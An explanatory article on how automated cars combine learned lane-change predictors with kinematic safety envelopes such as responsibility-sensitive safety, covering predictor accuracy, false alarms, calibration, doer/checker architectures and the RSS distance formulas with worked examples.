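# Learned Motion Prediction Inside Kinematic Safety Envelopes for Automated Vehicles

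## How an automated car predicts, plans and checks its motion

An automated vehicle must choose its path without knowing what the drivers around it will do. Its software therefore forecasts their motion over the next few seconds, usually with a model trained on recorded traffic. Because some forecasts are wrong, many designs add a safety envelope, a set of limits on the vehicle's own position, speed and acceleration. The software calculates these limits from the equations of motion and stated assumptions about other road users. The best-known rules of this kind are responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), which the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017. The guarantees such rules provide when a forecast is wrong depend a good deal on how designers connect the rules to the forecasts.

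For example, an automated vehicle, which engineers call the ego vehicle, may be in the right-hand lane of a three-lane motorway and need to move to the middle lane, where a gray car is alongside it. The forecasting model gives a 90 percent probability that the gray car will soon move to the left lane. That would free the space beside the ego vehicle, but if the gray car stays and the ego vehicle changes lanes based on the forecast, the two will collide.

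### From sensors to steering

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes classical driving software as a chain of four modules. Perception turns sensor data into a list of objects with positions and speeds, such as the gray car traveling at 30 meters per second. Prediction forecasts where those objects will go over the next several seconds. A model that does this is a motion predictor, and one that outputs a probability for each maneuver (keep lane, change left, change right) is a maneuver predictor. The 90 percent in the example is one of these probabilities. The planning module, or planner, chooses the ego vehicle's path and speed. Control converts that path into commands for steering, throttle and brakes.

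Nothing in this chain catches a bad forecast. The planner treats the forecast's 90 percent like any other input, and the control module will accurately follow a path based on a mistake. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) also calls the interfaces between modules brittle, because a predictor can produce futures that the planner cannot use effectively.

Partly for that reason, many developers now train the modules together as an "end-to-end" system. Some of these systems skip prediction as a separate step; *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) gives the example of a network that maps a camera image, a few measurements and a high-level command straight to a driving action. Others keep recognizable internal parts, which developers train to improve the final driving behavior. A safety envelope can work with either kind because it needs only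 a proposed motion to check and the positions and speeds of other road users.

### Why the planner needs forecasts at all

A planner would soon run out of room if it took the simpler approach of dropping the forecast and keeping clear of every position that any vehicle in view could reach. Engineers call the set of all positions a road user could occupy at a given time its reachable set. Suppose the gray car can brake at 8 meters per second squared and accelerate at 2. Its front bumper could be anywhere in a 5-meter stretch of road after one second and a 45-meter stretch after three, by which time the car may also have changed lanes.

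Roboticists call this result the freezing robot problem. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains that the cautious predictions for nearby people or vehicles together cover every way forward, so the robot stops. Milder forms are more common on the road. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) gives the example of an automated vehicle creeping across an intersection.

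Bouzidi, Derajic and colleagues (2025), in *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC*, compared how planners perform when they use a forecast in different ways. They simulated 100 merges into a gap among three other vehicles, using a learned predictor that gave six possible futures for each vehicle. One planner relied on the most likely future. Another looked for a single plan compatible with the four most likely. Their own planner kept two plans that began with the same moves and then diverged, so the car could see what the other vehicles were doing before committing to one plan.

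| Planner | Merged | Aborted | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest forecast only | 87% | 7% | 6% |
| One plan for four forecasts | 87% | 13% | 0% |
| Two branching plans | 96% | 4% | 0% |

The cautious planner prepared for only four forecasts, far less than everything physics permits, and still gave up almost twice as often as the trusting one. Forecasts are therefore useful because they limit what a planner has to prepare for. The zeros in the last column are weaker evidence of safety than they look, because a hundred runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3 percent. The other drivers were also simulated, and the test did not cover a driver who does something that none of the forecasts contains.

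Better forecasts alone would not stop the car from freezing either, because other drivers react to the ego vehicle. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (Naumann, Lauer and Stiller, 2018) simulated two automated cars meeting at a narrow stretch of road. Each predicted that the other would continue at constant speed, so both stopped before the narrowing and stayed there. When the planner instead modeled the other car as trying to get through comfortably, one went first and the other followed. Merging into dense traffic is similar because another driver usually has to make room. A car that waits for a gap large enough to disturb nobody will block the road.

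### Three promises about collisions

People who call a vehicle "provably safe" may mean that it will not collide whatever others do, that it will not collide as long as others stay within stated limits, or that it will never cause a collision.

No automated car can be guaranteed to avoid collisions regardless of what other road users do. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), the Mobileye paper that introduced RSS, illustrates this with a car that has other cars ahead, behind and on both sides. If the driver on the left swerves into it, the car has no free space to escape to, so no steering or braking can prevent the crash, however quickly it reacts. Any busy motorway with more than two lanes will put a car in this position, and ruling it out would mean, in the paper's words, "staying in the parking lot".

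Designers can mathematically prove a safety guarantee that depends on stated limits. They specify what other road users might do (the car ahead brakes no harder than a certain rate, for example) and prove that the ego vehicle avoids a collision as long as those assumptions hold. The range of actions that an envelope assumes and must withstand is often called reasonably foreseeable behavior. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, gives the example of a comet hitting the car in front and stopping it dead, which falls outside this range.

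Choosing the limits is the hard part. If the car ahead brakes harder than the assumed maximum, the proof no longer applies and the ego vehicle may hit it. Raising the assumed maximum covers more cases but lengthens the gap the ego vehicle must keep. In the extreme, the software would have to treat every moving car ahead as stationary. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these limits.

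RSS aims to guarantee that an automated vehicle never causes a collision. It translates the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care not to harm others, into distances and required responses. Hasuo describes the result as a contract in which the ego vehicle relies on others to drive responsibly and must drive so that they can rely on it.

This promise is easily confused with the one about limits, because the proof uses the same assumptions. The two differ when a road user exceeds an assumed limit. Suppose the car ahead has excellent tires and brakes harder than the envelope allowed for to avoid a child, and the ego vehicle runs into it. The conditional promise is not broken, because its condition did not hold. Whether the ego vehicle caused the crash is a legal question, and the equations can settle it only if the law has accepted the assumed limit. Official records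 may not settle it. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) lists three collisions between Waymo's driverless cars and road users whom a larger vehicle had hidden from view, and notes that the reports assign no blame.

### A complex driver and a simple check

Counting crashes over many miles of driving is an impractical way to establish that an automated car is safe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that human driving results in about one fatal accident per million hours, and argue that the public will expect machines to do a thousand times better. Demonstrating that would take roughly 30 billion miles of driving, which would have to be repeated after even a one-line change to the planning code. Testing and mathematical verification before deployment both help, but *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026)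 concludes that neither can guarantee that a learned system will meet only situations its designers anticipated.

The usual way around this is to leave the complex component unproven and pair it with a simple one that can overrule it. The computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues introduced this idea in the 1990s as the Simplex architecture. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it was originally meant for trying out new controllers on safety-critical machines without endangering them. A high-performance controller normally runs the machine, and a monitor hands control to a simple, safe controller when danger approaches. Hasuo shows how RSS fits this design, with the monitor checking the safety distances and the safe controller braking as prescribed until those distances are restored.

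Safety engineers also call the pair the doer and the checker. On the motorway, the doer proposes steering left. The checker rejects this because the gray car alongside is too close, so the ego vehicle stays in its lane.

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, worked out when the checker's guarantee is independent of the doer. Every command must pass through the check, and the check must produce a whole set of permitted actions that contains no unsafe ones. This is stricter than testing proposals one at a time, which is not enough because planners try many candidates. If a test wrongly passes 5 percent of unsafe proposals, and its errors are independent, a planner that submits ten unsafe proposals has a 40 percent chance of getting at least one through. With fifty proposals, the chance is 92 percent. Where the stricter conditions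 hold, the bound on the risk depends on the chance that the checker has misjudged the current situation and the chance that the design-time proof fails, but not on the doer. Engineers can therefore retrain the doer without changing the bound, although a bad doer makes the car hesitate more.

The checker's own perception of the road remains a weak point, because separating the checker from the component it checks gives little protection if both rely on the same faulty camera. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) lists what a safety case has to examine: shared sensors, power, processors, communication, timing, memory and ways of failing. The safety case must also show that the monitor detects danger early enough and that the fallback can keep the vehicle safe. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) similarly counts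 the sensor hardware and the low-level controls, along with the monitor, as the small base that everyone has to trust.

Koopman, Kane and Black propose a harsher test in *Command Override Anti-Pattern for autonomous system safety* (2019), which asks whether the doer could cause a crash if it were malicious and knew every detail of the design. If it could, the doer is safety-critical, and its makers must build it to that standard. The paper describes designs that fail because the safety layer takes over only when a regular "I am alive" signal from the driving computer stops. A timer can keep sending that signal after much of the driving software has crashed.

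### Checking use and relaxing use

The software can use a forecast in two ways. In checking use, the forecast informs the plan, but the software computes the safety envelope without the forecast and can override a plan that violates it. In relaxing use, the software can loosen the envelope based on the forecast.

Naumann and colleagues built an early example of checking use. Their planner relies on other drivers to cooperate, which they admit is risky when the forecast is that somebody will yield, so a separate safety check runs in parallel 100 times a second. In one simulation, they gave the planner a 99 percent probability that an approaching car with right of way would turn off. The car went straight on, and the ego vehicle braked late. Under checking use, the consequences of a wrong forecast are roughly limited to discomfort and lost time. Nyberg and colleagues try to reduce these consequences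 by planning with the likely future and the reachable set together, so that the planner already has a way out if the likely future doesn't happen.

On the motorway, under checking use, the ego vehicle may signal and match its speed to the expected gap, but it may not move sideways until the gray car has made room. Under relaxing use, the 90 percent figure could reduce the required side distance, so the ego vehicle could start to move over earlier.

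Simple checkers forbid a lot of harmless driving, which makes it tempting to let the doer override them. Koopman, Kane and Black mention a vehicle that cannot enter a tight alley because its safety layer keeps a generous margin around every obstacle. A more exact checker would permit more, but it would also be more complex and so harder to get right. The shortcut is to let the doer send the checker a "trust me, this is OK" signal, which they call unsafe. Wan and colleagues reach the same conclusion formally. A suggestion from the doer does no harm if it can only shrink the set of permitted actions, but a rule that waives the check when the doer reports high confidence lets the doer bypass the checker.

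The checker can use some learned inputs without losing its guarantee, though. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) let a safety layer that guards against missed obstacles use a learned lane detector, so that the car brakes fully only for obstacles in its own lane. They prove that this preserves the original guarantee if lane detection and obstacle detection do not depend on each other, and that it breaks the guarantee if the learned information feeds the function being guarded. Their implementation may not meet the independence condition, because one neural network produces both the lane estimates and the obstacle detections from the same sensors, so a single fault could corrupt both. If both fail, using the lane data makes a crash more likely than it would be with the stricter layer, which does not use it.

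The paper covers stationary obstacles and does not deal with motion forecasts, but applying its rule to forecasts counts against using them to relax the envelope, because the envelope is meant to check the planner's path and that path depends on the forecast.

Some designers accept this and try to make the forecast trustworthy enough. *FloCOS* (2026) predicts a region that each surrounding vehicle will occupy at each future time step, and the planner must keep the ego vehicle out of these regions. If the surrounding vehicles stay inside their regions and the ego vehicle stays outside them, there is no collision at those steps. The guarantee depends on coverage, the share of cases in which a vehicle's true future falls inside its predicted region. If coverage is 95 percent for each vehicle and misses are independent, five surrounding vehicles all stay inside their regions only 77 percent of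 the time.

Fixed limits are also guesses about human behavior, and drivers sometimes exceed them, which is a fair point in favor of relaxing use. But a driver who brakes harder than the assumed limit does so whether or not the forecast was right. Under relaxing use, the failures coincide because the same wrong 90 percent forecast that sends the ego vehicle toward the gray car also removes the distance it would have needed to stop.

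## What a lane-change predictor gets right and wrong

Abouras and Elias (2026), in *From Observation to Prediction*, trained a maneuver predictor on two sets of drone videos of German motorways. The highD set shows straight stretches, and the exiD set shows places where ramps join or leave. *Multi-Scenario Highway Lane-Change Intention Prediction* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used the same recordings and reports about 110,500 vehicles in highD and 69,000 in exiD, each in roughly 16 hours of video.

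### How the network learns

The model predicts the maneuver of one target vehicle at a time from five video frames, which cover a fifth of a second of traffic. For each frame, it receives six numbers for the target vehicle: its position, velocity and acceleration along and across the road. It also receives the distance, relative speed and relative acceleration of up to eight surrounding vehicles, which adds another 24. From the 150 numbers for all five frames, it selects one of three labels: keep lane, change left or change right. The label describes what the target vehicle does after a set time, called the prediction horizon. Abouras and Elias tested horizons of 1, 2, 3 and 4 seconds. They chose that range after finding that experienced drivers took between 2 and 6 seconds to change lanes on empty motorways.

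The model is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a type of recurrent network that processes the frames in order and carries a memory from one to the next. Learned gates control what it keeps and discards. Training adjusts the network to reduce a penalty, which is larger when the network gave a lower probability to the maneuver the vehicle actually made. Abouras and Elias went through the training data 100 times and kept a fifth of all the data for testing. They also evened out the numbers of the three maneuvers in both the training and test data, because vehicles keep their lane most of the time.

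One version of the predictor used a single network to predict which of the three maneuvers the vehicle would make. The other used one network to predict whether the vehicle would change lanes and another to predict the direction. The table gives the accuracy of each, in percent.

| Horizon | Motorway: all three | Motorway: change or keep | Motorway: left or right | Ramps: all three | Ramps: change or keep | Ramps: left or right |
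|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 97.8 | 98.6 | 100 | 82.8 | 87.8 | 96.7 |
| 2 s | 98.4 | 98.8 | 100 | 82.3 | 87.5 | 94.5 |
| 3 s | 97.4 | 97.6 | 100 | 78.1 | 85.5 | 93.4 |
| 4 s | 94.6 | 94.4 | 99.5 | 76.9 | 83.3 | 82.2 |

On plain motorway the network hardly ever confuses left with right, so nearly all its errors are about whether a car will change lanes. Near ramps it makes about eight times as many errors at the 1-second horizon, and at 4 seconds it gets the direction wrong in almost a fifth of cases. The network that predicts whether a car will change lanes finds 82.5 percent of lane changes at that horizon. If the two networks' errors are independent, together they get both the change and its direction right for about 68 percent of lane changes.

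The inputs probably cause part of the difficulty. The 150 numbers don't include where a lane ends or which lane leads to the exit, so the network has to work out what it can from position. They also cover only a fifth of a second of history, which is very little. Shi and colleagues got their best results from 1 second of history on straight motorway but needed 6 seconds near ramps.

The ramp scores may still be too favorable. Position along the road was among the inputs that most influenced the network, which suggests that it partly learned where vehicles change lanes at these particular sites. Abouras and Elias do not say whether the same vehicles or sites appear in both the training and test data. Their network also takes about a second to produce a forecast, which, as they acknowledge, makes the 1-second horizon useless. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (Kılınç,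 Kleikamp and Viti, 2026) describes a much faster predictor, which needs less than a tenth of a millisecond on a laptop.

Shi and colleagues ran a stricter test, training on some locations and testing on others. They also break the results down by maneuver, using the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of predicted lane changes that are correct) with recall (the share of real lane changes detected). Their best model was a large set of decision trees, not a neural network. On plain motorway, its F1 score fell from 90 percent at 1 second to 80 percent at 3 seconds for left changes, and from 91 to 83 percent for right changes. Near ramps, it fell from 85 to 70 percent for left changes and from 86 to 71 percent for right changes. Scores for lane keeping were higher, staying above 99 percent on plain motorway and above 92 percent near ramps.

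### Scores that look comparable and are not

Other recent studies report figures in the same range, but they measured different things. De Cristofaro, Hofbaur and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of Lane Change Intentions of Human Drivers*, predicted whether a vehicle would cross the lane line at any moment within the next few seconds. Their transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, did better overall than an LSTM and a third kind of network. Byun and Kong (2026), in *DNC-IMM*, tested their model at exactly 1, 2 and 3 seconds before the crossing. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-View Interaction-Aware Lane Change Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, used samples that run from 2 seconds before the start of a lane change to 4 seconds after it, so much of each sample shows a maneuver already under way.

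| Study | Score on highD | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Abouras and Elias | 97.4% accuracy | 3-second horizon, equalized maneuvers |
| De Cristofaro and colleagues | 96.7% accuracy | Crossing within 3 seconds; half the samples are lane changes |
| Shi and colleagues | 99.1% accuracy, 87.6% average F1 | Lane change within 3 seconds, mostly lane keeping, new locations |
| Byun and Kong | 88.0% average F1 | Exactly 3 seconds before crossing, new recordings |
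| Lu and colleagues | About 97% precision and recall | From 2 seconds before the maneuver starts to 4 seconds after |

This table is a poor basis for ranking the models, since 99.1 percent and 87.6 percent are both scores for the same model on the same test. Even scores with the same name, data and labels can differ between papers. The follow-up paper *KnowLCP* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reported precision and recall of 97 to 98 percent for a new model and retested the 2025 model. The older model scored about 88 percent on highD, nine points below its original result, although both papers used the same number of samples and the same definition of a lane change. Comparisons within a single paper are more reliable, and they consistently show lower scores at longer horizons and near ramps.

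A high average accuracy can also hide poor accuracy in the cases that matter most. Lu and colleagues (2025) tested their model on hand-picked safety-critical lane changes, 100 from each of two datasets, where a wrong forecast could easily lead to a conflict. Their model got 74 percent of the highD cases right, and two older models got 10 and 11 percent. Random guessing among three maneuvers would get about 33 percent, so the selection probably favored cases that older models get wrong. Even so, the new model's drop from 97 to 74 percent is worrying.

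### Most alarms can be false even when accuracy is high

Vehicles rarely change lanes. In highD, Shi and colleagues found a ratio of lane-keeping to left-change to right-change samples of about 250:1:1 at the 1-second horizon and 80:1:1 at 3 seconds. A program that always predicted "no lane change" would be 99.2 percent accurate at 1 second but would never detect a lane change. Shi and colleagues attribute their 99 percent accuracies largely to this imbalance.

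The same imbalance limits how much a planner can rely on an alarm. Suppose that 2 percent of time windows contain a lane change, and that a detector catches 95 percent of them and raises a false alarm in 3 percent of the other windows. Out of 10,000 windows, 200 contain a lane change and the detector catches 190. The other 9,800 produce 294 false alarms. So 190 of the 484 alarms, or about 39 percent, are correct.

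*Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the general formula. With p for the share of windows that contain the event, R for recall and F for the false-alarm rate,

precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F).

On a test set where half the windows contain a lane change, 97 percent of the same detector's alarms would be correct. The detector's assumed error rates are realistic, since the transformer of De Cristofaro and colleagues had a recall of 96 percent and a false-alarm rate of 2.7 percent at 3 seconds on a balanced test. For 90 percent of its alarms to be correct in ordinary traffic, the example detector would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 3 percent to about 0.2 percent.

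Near ramps the problem is much smaller, because lane changes make up between a fifth and a half of the exiD samples. There, 89 to 97 percent of the example detector's alarms would be correct if it kept its recall and false-alarm rate, though the results above make it doubtful that it would. The calculation also counts windows, not separate incidents. Successive windows overlap, so a single drifting car can cause dozens of false alarms.

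### Earlier warnings cost more false alarms

A planner would like to know about a lane change as early as possible, but the evidence is weaker then. De Cristofaro and colleagues published full counts of right and wrong answers, from which these rates for their transformer follow:

| Forecast covers the next | Lane changes missed | False alarms among lane-keeping vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 3.9% | 2.7% |
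| 4 s | 10.5% | 4.3% |
| 5 s | 13.8% | 9.9% |
| 6 s | 16.1% | 14.8% |

The network's performance began to deteriorate for lane changes more than 2 to 3 seconds away, even when it was trained on longer periods. This is likely because these predictors depend heavily on sideways motion that has already begun. Kılınç and colleagues found that a simple model using only the target vehicle's speed and acceleration reached 91 percent accuracy at a 4-second horizon. Their best model, which also used the surrounding vehicles, reached 94.5 percent. Hiding 80 percent of the information on those other vehicles lowered its accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

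At a fixed horizon, developers can still trade missed lane changes against false alarms by moving the probability threshold at which the model reports a lane change. *A Survey on Data-Driven Modeling of Human Drivers' Lane-Changing Decisions* (2025) notes that missing a lane change can have much worse consequences than mistaking lane keeping for one. The predictor in *Evolutionary Physics-Informed Temporal Fusion for Lane-Change Intention Prediction* (2025) uses a decision rule that penalizes missed lane changes more heavily than false alarms. That makes sense if the ego vehicle responds to an alarm by leaving more room. But if the ego vehicle responds by moving into the space the gray car is predicted to vacate, a false alarm is the more dangerous error because it sends the ego vehicle toward an occupied lane, so the two uses need different thresholds.

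A model may also predict a lane change in one frame and drop the prediction in the next, which is of little use to a planner that has to commit to a path. Kılınç and colleagues combine each new estimate with the previous ones. This reduced reversals by about a third at similar accuracy and increased the share of lane changes that the model predicted early and kept predicting until the vehicle crossed the line.

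### Overconfidence

A planner that weighs risks needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that events predicted with 90 percent probability happen about 90 percent of the time. A model can usually pick the right maneuver and still be poorly calibrated if it assigns far too high a probability to its wrong predictions.

Balanced training data is one source of false confidence. Suppose half the windows in a model's training data contained a lane change, and the model gives a lane change a 90 percent probability, which is correct for that mixture. The starting odds were even, so the evidence multiplied them by 9. In traffic where 2 percent of windows contain a lane change, the starting odds are 1 to 49, and the same evidence raises them to only 9 to 49, or about 16 percent. Developers can easily correct for this if they know how common lane changes are, but the rate is different near a ramp, so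 a correction based on plain motorway will be wrong there.

Situations unlike the training data are harder to correct for. Huang and Barbu (2021), in *Predicting Lane Change Decision Making with Compact Support*, trained a small network on recordings from two American highways to predict whether a merge would go smoothly. They then tested it on artificial combinations of gaps and speeds far from any in the recordings. The network was more confident about a familiar case than an unfamiliar one in only about 16 percent of comparisons, while chance would give 50 percent. Ordinary networks of this type extend the patterns they have learned indefinitely, so their confidence tends to grow as the input moves away from the data. Averaging ten networks barely helped. A network designed to become less confident with distance from its training data raised the figure to 99 percent and lost only 0.3 points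 of accuracy. Because the test used invented inputs and only four measurements per case, it is better evidence that the problem exists than of its size in a modern car.

Kılınç and colleagues later tested calibration on real lane changes in the highD dataset. Their better model's predicted probabilities differed from observed frequencies by an average of 5.6 percentage points. A correction learned from separate data reduced this gap to 2.2 points without loss of accuracy. Before the correction, the gap was larger than average for predicted probabilities of 20 to 40 percent, where lane changes happened considerably more often than predicted. The highD recordings all come from German motorways in sunny daytime weather, so this result does not show whether the corrected probabilities would be reliable elsewhere.

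Results from general trajectory forecasting suggest that a lane-change predictor may be less accurate outside the dataset it was trained on. *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that one model's position error grew by 62 percent when researchers tested it on a dataset it was not trained on. Drone recordings add another gap, because a drone has an almost unobstructed view of every vehicle, while a predictor in the ego vehicle has to work with the view from the road. *HetroD* (2026) notes that recordings made from cars often contain broken tracks because other vehicles block the view.

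### Four errors that matter for safety

In a **missed lane change**, the model predicts that a vehicle will keep its lane, but the vehicle cuts in. The planner has not prepared for this, so the ego vehicle responds late. In the balanced test by De Cristofaro and colleagues, the model missed about one lane change in ten at 4 seconds.

In a false lane change, the model predicts a lane change that never happens. If it predicted that a car would move into the ego vehicle's path, the ego vehicle usually brakes unnecessarily. The error is more dangerous when the model predicts that a car will leave the ego vehicle's lane and the car stays.

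A driver may make the predicted maneuver, but later than the model forecast. A correct forecast that the gray car will leave doesn't help the ego vehicle if the planner treats the space as free two seconds too soon. *MoCAR* (2026), which describes a recent trajectory forecaster, reports that most of the forecaster's errors occur when it follows the path that best fits the map and the driver makes a later or less common maneuver. Abouras and Elias likewise found cases in which their network correctly detected movement toward another lane but no lane change followed within the horizon. Some benchmarks hide late forecasts. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) describes one that counts an answer as a prediction until the rear center of the vehicle reaches the lane marking, when the lane change is almost half complete.

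**The predictor may wrongly assume that the other driver will yield.** When the ego vehicle wants to merge, the driver behind the gap may slow down to make room, speed up to close it, or wait. Huang and Barbu examined 1,558 lane changes on one of their two highways. In 70 percent of them, the driver merged ahead of the car behind without forcing it to brake hard. In 10 percent, the merge forced hard braking, and in 20 percent, the driver gave up the gap and merged behind that car. On the other highway, the shares were 87, 2 and 11 percent, so a model that learned these rates on one road could be badly wrong on another. A three-maneuver predictor cannot detect a wrong assumption about yielding, because it classifies both a driver who brakes to let the ego vehicle in and one who accelerates to shut it out as keeping their lane.

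## Responsibility-sensitive safety: the distances and the required responses

A wrong forecast leaves the RSS distances unchanged. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues build them on five common-sense rules:

1. Do not hit the car in front.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Treat right of way as something others give, not something to take.
4. Be careful where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid a crash whenever this is possible without causing another.

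The rule about the car in front becomes a minimum following distance, and the rule about cutting in becomes a minimum sideways distance. The rule about right of way covers routes that cross or merge. A car on a side road may approach the junction as long as it can still stop before entering it, and drivers on the main road can rely on that. A driver with a green light must still brake for a car stuck in the intersection if there is enough distance to stop. Similarly, a car approaching a pedestrian who is waiting at a red light may keep its speed, but it must brake if the pedestrian steps out far enough ahead for it to stop. If the pedestrian steps out any closer and the car hits them, the car is not responsible under RSS.

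### The following distance

In the worst case that RSS considers, the car in front brakes as hard as an agreed limit allows. The ego vehicle behind it needs a moment to respond and happens to be accelerating at the time. It then brakes at a set minimum rate. The safe following distance is the smallest gap at which the two cars do not collide:

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_r) − v_f² / (2 b_f)

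The speeds of the rear and front cars are v_r and v_f, and ρ (rho) is the response time. The rear car accelerates at rate a during the response time and then brakes at rate b_r, while the front car brakes at rate b_f. A negative result counts as zero.

Suppose both cars are traveling at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 seconds, and the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The table shows the resulting distance in meters for two assumptions about the rear car's braking.

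| Term | What it measures | Rear car brakes at 4 m/s² | Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| v_r ρ | Travel at the current speed during the response time | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| ½ a ρ² | Extra travel from accelerating | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_r) | Braking from 31 m/s to a stop | 120.1 | 80.1 |
| − v_f² / (2 b_f) | Front car's braking distance | −56.3 | −56.3 |
| d | Required gap | 79.1 | 39.1 |

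Raising the rear car's minimum braking rate from 4 to 6 meters per second squared halves the gap, but the ego vehicle must then brake at 6 or harder every time the gap becomes too small. The minimum is therefore a commitment about how the ego vehicle will drive, while the front car's maximum braking rate is a guess about another vehicle. Hasuo describes the rear car's rate as the hardest braking that is still comfortable and gives 4 as an example.

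Comparing the two stopping points is enough only if the front car brakes harder than the rear car. In that case, once the rear car is the faster of the two, it stays faster until it stops, so the gap is smallest either at the start or when the rear car stops. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) showed in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* that a rear car with better brakes may hit the front car midway through the braking, even if its calculated stopping point is behind that of the front car. For example, if the rear car brakes at 8 and the front car at 4, with the other values as before, the formula gives a required gap of zero, but the rear car would gain 1.9 meters on the front car before becoming the slower of the two. Koopman and colleagues add a second formula for such cases.

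When two cars approach each other in the same lane, both must be able to stop, so RSS sets the minimum safe distance to the sum of their stopping distances. The car on the wrong side of the road has to brake harder than the other. Suppose both are traveling at 20 meters per second, and the car on the wrong side brakes at 4 meters per second squared while the other brakes at 3. With the same response time and acceleration as above, the minimum safe distance is about 149 meters.

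### The sideways distance

RSS calculates the sideways distance for the worst case, in which both cars accelerate toward each other during the response time and then brake until neither is moving sideways. It adds a fixed margin, μ, because cars always wobble a little in their lanes. A car counts as driving straight, with zero sideways speed, if it returns to the same sideways position before straying by half of μ. This depends on where the car goes next, so software can apply the definition exactly only in hindsight.

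Let car 1 be on the left and car 2 on the right, with sideways speeds v₁ and v₂ that are positive toward the right. After accelerating toward each other at rate a for the response time, the cars have speeds u₁ = v₁ + aρ and u₂ = v₂ − aρ. They then brake sideways at rate b. With the brackets multiplied out, the formula in the 2017 paper is

d = μ + (v₁ + u₁) ρ / 2 + u₁² / (2b) − (v₂ + u₂) ρ / 2 + u₂² / (2b).

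The terms with subscript 1 measure how far the left car moves to the right, and those with subscript 2 measure how far the right car moves to the left. If the four terms add up to less than zero, the minimum lateral distance is μ.

The last term is wrong for a right-hand car that is moving away. Squaring u₂ removes its sign, so the formula always treats the car's braking distance as movement toward the left-hand car. Suppose the right-hand car is still moving away at 1 meter per second when the response time ends, and then brakes sideways at 1 meter per second squared. It drifts another half meter away, but the formula counts half a meter toward the left-hand car, so the required gap can be up to a meter too large. The left-hand car's braking term has the same flaw.

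This error makes the ego vehicle more cautious than necessary, so it does not cause crashes. It matters for lane changes because it arises when two cars move sideways in the same direction, as when the gray car from the motorway example moves left and the ego vehicle follows it across. Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018) noticed in *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* that the 2017 paper does not seem to consider this case, and left it open in their own version. Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz (2026) reprint the formula unchanged in *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services*.

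### Who has to respond

Two cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, so RSS defines a situation as dangerous only when both distances are below their safe minimums. Cars following each other in one lane are always too close sideways and depend on the following distance for safety, while cars driving side by side are always too close lengthwise and depend on the sideways distance.

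The proper response depends on which safe distance was violated last. If it was the following distance, the rear car may drive freely within the assumed acceleration limit during the response time, and must then brake at b_r or harder until the distance is safe again. If it has stopped, it must not set off. The front car only has to avoid braking harder than b_f. If the sideways distance was violated last, both cars must brake their sideways motion after the response time and may not move toward each other again until the danger has passed.

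This rule determines who is responsible for a cut-in. Suppose another car at the same speed moves into the ego vehicle's lane 50 meters ahead. With a required gap of 79 meters, the cars were already too close lengthwise, so the sideways distance was violated last and the other driver should have stopped moving over. With a required gap of 39 meters, the same cut-in is acceptable. If the other driver then slows and the gap shrinks below 39 meters, the ego vehicle has to brake. The choice between 4 and 6 meters per second squared therefore also determines which driver is at fault.

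Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that no collisions happen if everyone responds properly. The proof starts with two cars in a situation that is not dangerous. Before they can collide, the situation must first become dangerous. At that moment, the cars have only just reached the last of the safe distances, and the paper defines each distance so that the proper response, started then, prevents a collision. The response continues until the situation is safe again or the cars are no longer getting closer. The same argument then applies from each new safe moment.

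The argument covers one pair of cars at a time, but it extends to heavy traffic because the duties never conflict. The ego vehicle calculates a braking limit for each neighbor and obeys the strictest. The duties could conflict if a front car also had to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, because it might then have to accelerate for one neighbor and brake for another.

The proof assumes less cooperation from other drivers when the ego vehicle is following a car than when it is beside one. When following, the ego vehicle can prevent a rear-end collision by its own response, provided the front car brakes no harder than the assumed limit and does not reverse. When two cars are side by side, the proof holds only if both drivers respond properly, so an ego vehicle that holds its line perfectly still has no guarantee against a neighbor who keeps moving toward it.

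### What a computer has checked

The 2017 paper's proofs were done by hand, and it omits the one for the sideways formula as straightforward. Roohi and colleagues rewrote the basic rules precisely enough for a computer and found several inconsistencies. For example, the required following distance can shrink to almost nothing, while the sideways distance always includes μ. The rules also assume that every car knows the others' exact speeds without delay. Roohi and colleagues examined nine automatic verification tools and concluded that none could even express the problem.

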